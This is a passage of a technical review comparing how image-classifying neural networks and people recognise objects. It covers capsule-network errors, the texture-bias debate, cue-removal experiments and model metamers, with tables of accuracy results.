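The 2022 version describes some of ORA's mistakes as human-like, but this was the researchers' own impression. For example, ORA reconstructed a 1 with a zigzag line across it as a 7, and reconstructed a 4 as a 9 when specks of noise joined the 4's upright strokes. Ahn and colleagues collected data from people for the 2024 version.

In the first experiment, more than 140 students pressed a key as soon as they recognised a corrupted digit and then typed it. The researchers had chosen 480 images according to how many passes ORA needed. The students took 985 milliseconds on average for images that needed one pass, 1,170 for two or three passes, and 1,265 for four or five. Across images, the correlation between number of passes and reaction time was 0.33.

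A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in reaction times. The correlation may be lower for an ordinary sample of digits, because the researchers deliberately included many images that needed several passes, whereas images with shape-preserving corruptions needed only 1.4 on average. An ordinary convolutional network always takes one pass, but its confidence varies between images. Comparing that confidence with reaction times would show whether the number of passes predicts anything beyond an image's general difficulty.

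In the second experiment, 184 students saw corrupted digits that ORA and the two-layer convolutional network had misclassified as different digits. The students chose which wrong answer a person would be more likely to give. They favoured ORA's answer for all six kinds of corruption tested. For fog, they chose it about two thirds of the time.

The students judged which mistake seemed plausible, which doesn't show that they would make it themselves. The first experiment recorded people's wrong answers, but only on images that ORA had classified correctly, so there were no ORA errors to compare with theirs. A test for shared errors would require people and both networks to classify the same unselected images, and a chance-corrected measure such as κ to compare their errors. CapsNet was included only in the accuracy comparison, but its design is similar enough to ORA's to suggest that feedback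 could make a capsule network's errors seem more sensible to people.

### Shape and texture in conflict

In a 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and others created images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. In this cue-conflict test, the shape and the texture belong to different classes. People mostly classified the images by shape, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks have a built-in texture bias.

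Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that a network can prefer one cue when cues conflict without depending on it. It might rely heavily on shape in ordinary photographs and still follow the texture in an artificial image where the texture is more prominent.

They also raise three objections to how the test was carried out:

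- The process that transferred the texture also transferred colours and small pieces of outline, so the texture cue was not purely texture.
- It covered the background as well as the object. A convolutional network combines evidence from the whole image, so the texture class had an advantage.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have led them to pay attention to shape.

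The last objection applies only to people and the second mainly to networks. Both would exaggerate the difference between them.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of a wing, they used a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting each photograph to greyscale.

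The test used 800 photographs in 16 categories. Twenty people saw each image for 0.2 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on the original images.

| Observer or network | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Reduced texture | No colour |
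|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
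| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture and 72% when the 6 × 6 shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

This comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have caused a much larger loss.

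Comparing people and networks on the same change avoids this problem. When the filter reduced texture, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost ten times as much. The network therefore depends on texture much more than people do, even though it depends on local shape more than the phrase "texture bias" suggests. The 2019 study may have been wrong about which cue the network relies on most but right that the network differs from people.

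The choice of photographs could also affect the results. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected the images that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and these may over-represent the patterns that this kind of network uses. They also note that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, and that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which could have prepared those networks for the test.

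Training had a large effect. A modern training procedure raised ResNet-50's accuracy remaining after the 6 × 6 shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%, with no change to the architecture. That is close to the score of the original vision transformer, ViT, so using a transformer is not enough to close the gap with people. ViT, DeiT and CLIP ViT all have 86.6 million parameters, yet their scores range from 63.6% to 75.8%. The CLIP network, which learned from images paired with text, came within about three points of people in every column. EfficientNet scored 24.0%, so modern training is not always enough either.

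The features a network uses also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. The networks trained on medical images generally relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite photographs relied more on texture. A finding about which features a network uses to recognise house numbers may therefore not apply to the same architecture trained on animals.

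The results affect one of the arguments for capsules, the "Picasso problem" of a face with shuffled parts, although none of the 12 networks compared with people was a capsule network. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the researchers shuffled nine pieces of a photograph. They would certainly have noticed something wrong, but could still name the object, presumably because a single piece often contains a whole head or wheel. A network that failed to recognise an object whenever its parts were out of place would be less like people on this test. A classifier's answer measures only whether it recognises the parts, which is a separate ability from noticing that they are in the wrong arrangement.

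### Images with the same internal response

A network can use the same cues as people and still ignore differences that people find obvious. Feather and colleagues tested for this with model metamers, which are images made to produce the same activity inside a network as a natural photograph. People could hardly recognise metamers made from the late stages of standard networks.

Feather and colleagues made metamers from versions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet trained on stylised images, which reduce texture bias by encouraging a network to use shape. People found these metamers as hard to recognise as those from the ordinary versions. A network can therefore become more human-like on the cue-conflict test without acquiring more human-like invariances.

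Feather and colleagues also tested four self-supervised networks, which train without class labels. These networks mostly learn to give similar responses to differently cropped or altered versions of the same picture. Metamers from some of their intermediate stages were more recognisable, but people could again barely recognise those from the late stages.

Adversarial training made metamers from both ResNet-50 and AlexNet easier to recognise, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, metamers from late stages were harder to recognise than natural photographs. More robust networks also did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

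Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. In general, other networks tended to misclassify the same metamers that people did. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than something every good classifier must ignore to do the task.

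People might have such peculiarities too, in which case the result would be less of a difference between people and networks. No one can generate metamers for an individual person in the same way, because that requires access to the person's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that the peculiarities are not an unavoidable part of recognising objects, because changes in training and architecture reduced them considerably.

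Human-like invariance requires recognisable metamers, but they are not enough to show it. A system that copied every pixel to its output would pass the metamer test, because only the original image could produce the same response, yet it would not recognise anything. The network must therefore also perform the recognition task.

### How the method of making the images affects the result

Researchers have disagreed about whether the late layers of networks have human-like invariances. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the way in which different studies generated their images. Let g(x) be the network's internal response to an image x, and xₜ the natural image to match. A program starts from random pixels and reduces

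L(x) = ‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖₂ / ‖g(xₜ)‖₂ + λR(x).

The first term measures the mismatch in the network's response. The second term, R, is optional and favors certain kinds of image, and λ sets its strength. Many different images can produce nearly the same response, so R strongly influences which of them the program finds.

Nanda and colleagues compared three versions of the program. The first, with R = 0, did not favour any kind of image. The second favoured smooth images, as many well-known visualisations of networks do. The third favoured images as different as possible from the natural one, according to LPIPS, an automatic measure of how similar two images look to people.

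For a standard ResNet-50, images made without a preference looked like the random starting pixels, while those made with the smoothness preference showed some colours and patterns from the natural photograph. Someone who saw only the smooth images might conclude that the network had human-like invariances. With the third version, even adversarially trained networks produced images that looked nothing like the original.

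The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each image generated without a preference looked more like the natural image or the random starting pixels. Each survey had 100 images and three participants. The table shows how often, as a percentage of answers, participants chose the natural image.

| Network | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
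|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 5.3 | 99.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.2 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.2 | 82.0 | – | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.8 | 98.7 | – | – |

Training made the largest difference here too, but the architecture also mattered. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, VGG16 scored 38.8% and ResNet-18 scored 96.0%, but their scores on ImageNet were nearly equal. Results from a single dataset could therefore be misleading about how much the architecture contributes.

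The scores for adversarially trained networks seem much better than Feather and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ. An image can look more like a dog than like random pixels without being recognisable as a dog. Nanda and colleagues also gave people a harder task, matching generated images to three similar-looking photographs. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 still scored 97.1%, so its images must have kept a lot of detail. But these participants could see the original photographs, whereas Feather and colleagues' participants had to name a category.

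Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS in place of human judges to compare more networks than people could assess. LPIPS ranked the networks in broadly the same order as people did but often gave much lower scores. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it selected the natural image 53.6% of the time, compared with 99.5% for people. The automated scores are therefore more useful for ranking networks than for judging how closely a network matches human vision.

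This matters most for the version that made the images look different from the original. Almost every network scored close to zero, but the researchers used LPIPS both to make the images and to judge them. People judged only the images made without a preference. The pictures Nanda and colleagues show look very different from the originals, but the exact scores reflect LPIPS more than human judgment.

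Nanda and colleagues recommend using no preference when comparing networks, because a smoothness preference hides how networks differ from people and the opposite preference makes nearly every network fail. In their larger comparison, the best results came from networks that had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and were trained without labels on adversarially altered images. Training without labels had not been enough on its own in Feather and colleagues' experiments, so combining it with adversarially altered images is probably important.

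### Matching a capsule network's response

Feather and colleagues ran these tests on conventional architectures such as ResNet and VGG, as did Nanda and colleagues. The nearest experiments with capsules are by Peer and colleagues, whose images of scattered bright pixels strongly activated class capsules, and by Punjabi and colleagues, whose images were recognisable digits. Neither set of images strictly counts as metamers, because the researchers mostly maximised a capsule's output instead of matching its response to a natural image. The filter in Punjabi and colleagues' search also acts like the smoothness preference that Nanda and colleagues advise against.

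CapsNet would allow a more precise metamer test than most networks. Researchers could generate one set of images that match all 160 numbers in the class capsules for an MNIST digit, and another that match only the ten capsule lengths that decide the answer. If people recognised the digits in the first set but not in the second, the capsules would contain information about the digit's appearance that the network does not use to choose a class.

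The reconstruction detector would treat these two sets differently, because an image that matched all 160 numbers would have the same reconstruction as the natural digit, while one that matched only the lengths could have a different one. People should therefore label the images before the detector is applied.

### Measuring people's metamers directly

All these experiments start with images that a network treats as equivalent and then ask people about them. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, started with differences that people cannot see. Participants briefly saw an original photograph and an altered version, in random order, followed by a third image identical to one of them. They had to say which one it matched. A program adjusted the size of the alteration based on their answers until it found the point at which they could no longer tell the images apart.

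Kamao and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of filters in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 responded together across a whole image, at an early, a middle and a late layer. They then altered photographs along the main directions in which these measurements vary. The network determined the kinds of alteration but not the point at which people noticed them.

People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to those based on later layers. Kamao and colleagues interpret this as a weaker match between people and the network in early visual processing. Feather and colleagues had found the largest mismatch at late stages, but they asked a different question. Someone may miss a slight change in the grain of an image, to which the network's early layers respond, and still recognise the animal in it. Kamao and colleagues also scaled the changes by the typical variation of each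 measurement across 1,000 photographs, and a different unit could alter which layers people appear more sensitive to.

The measurements combine responses from all positions in the image, so they describe its texture more than the arrangement of its parts. Applying this method to capsules would require directions based on position and pose, which capsule vectors are supposed to encode.
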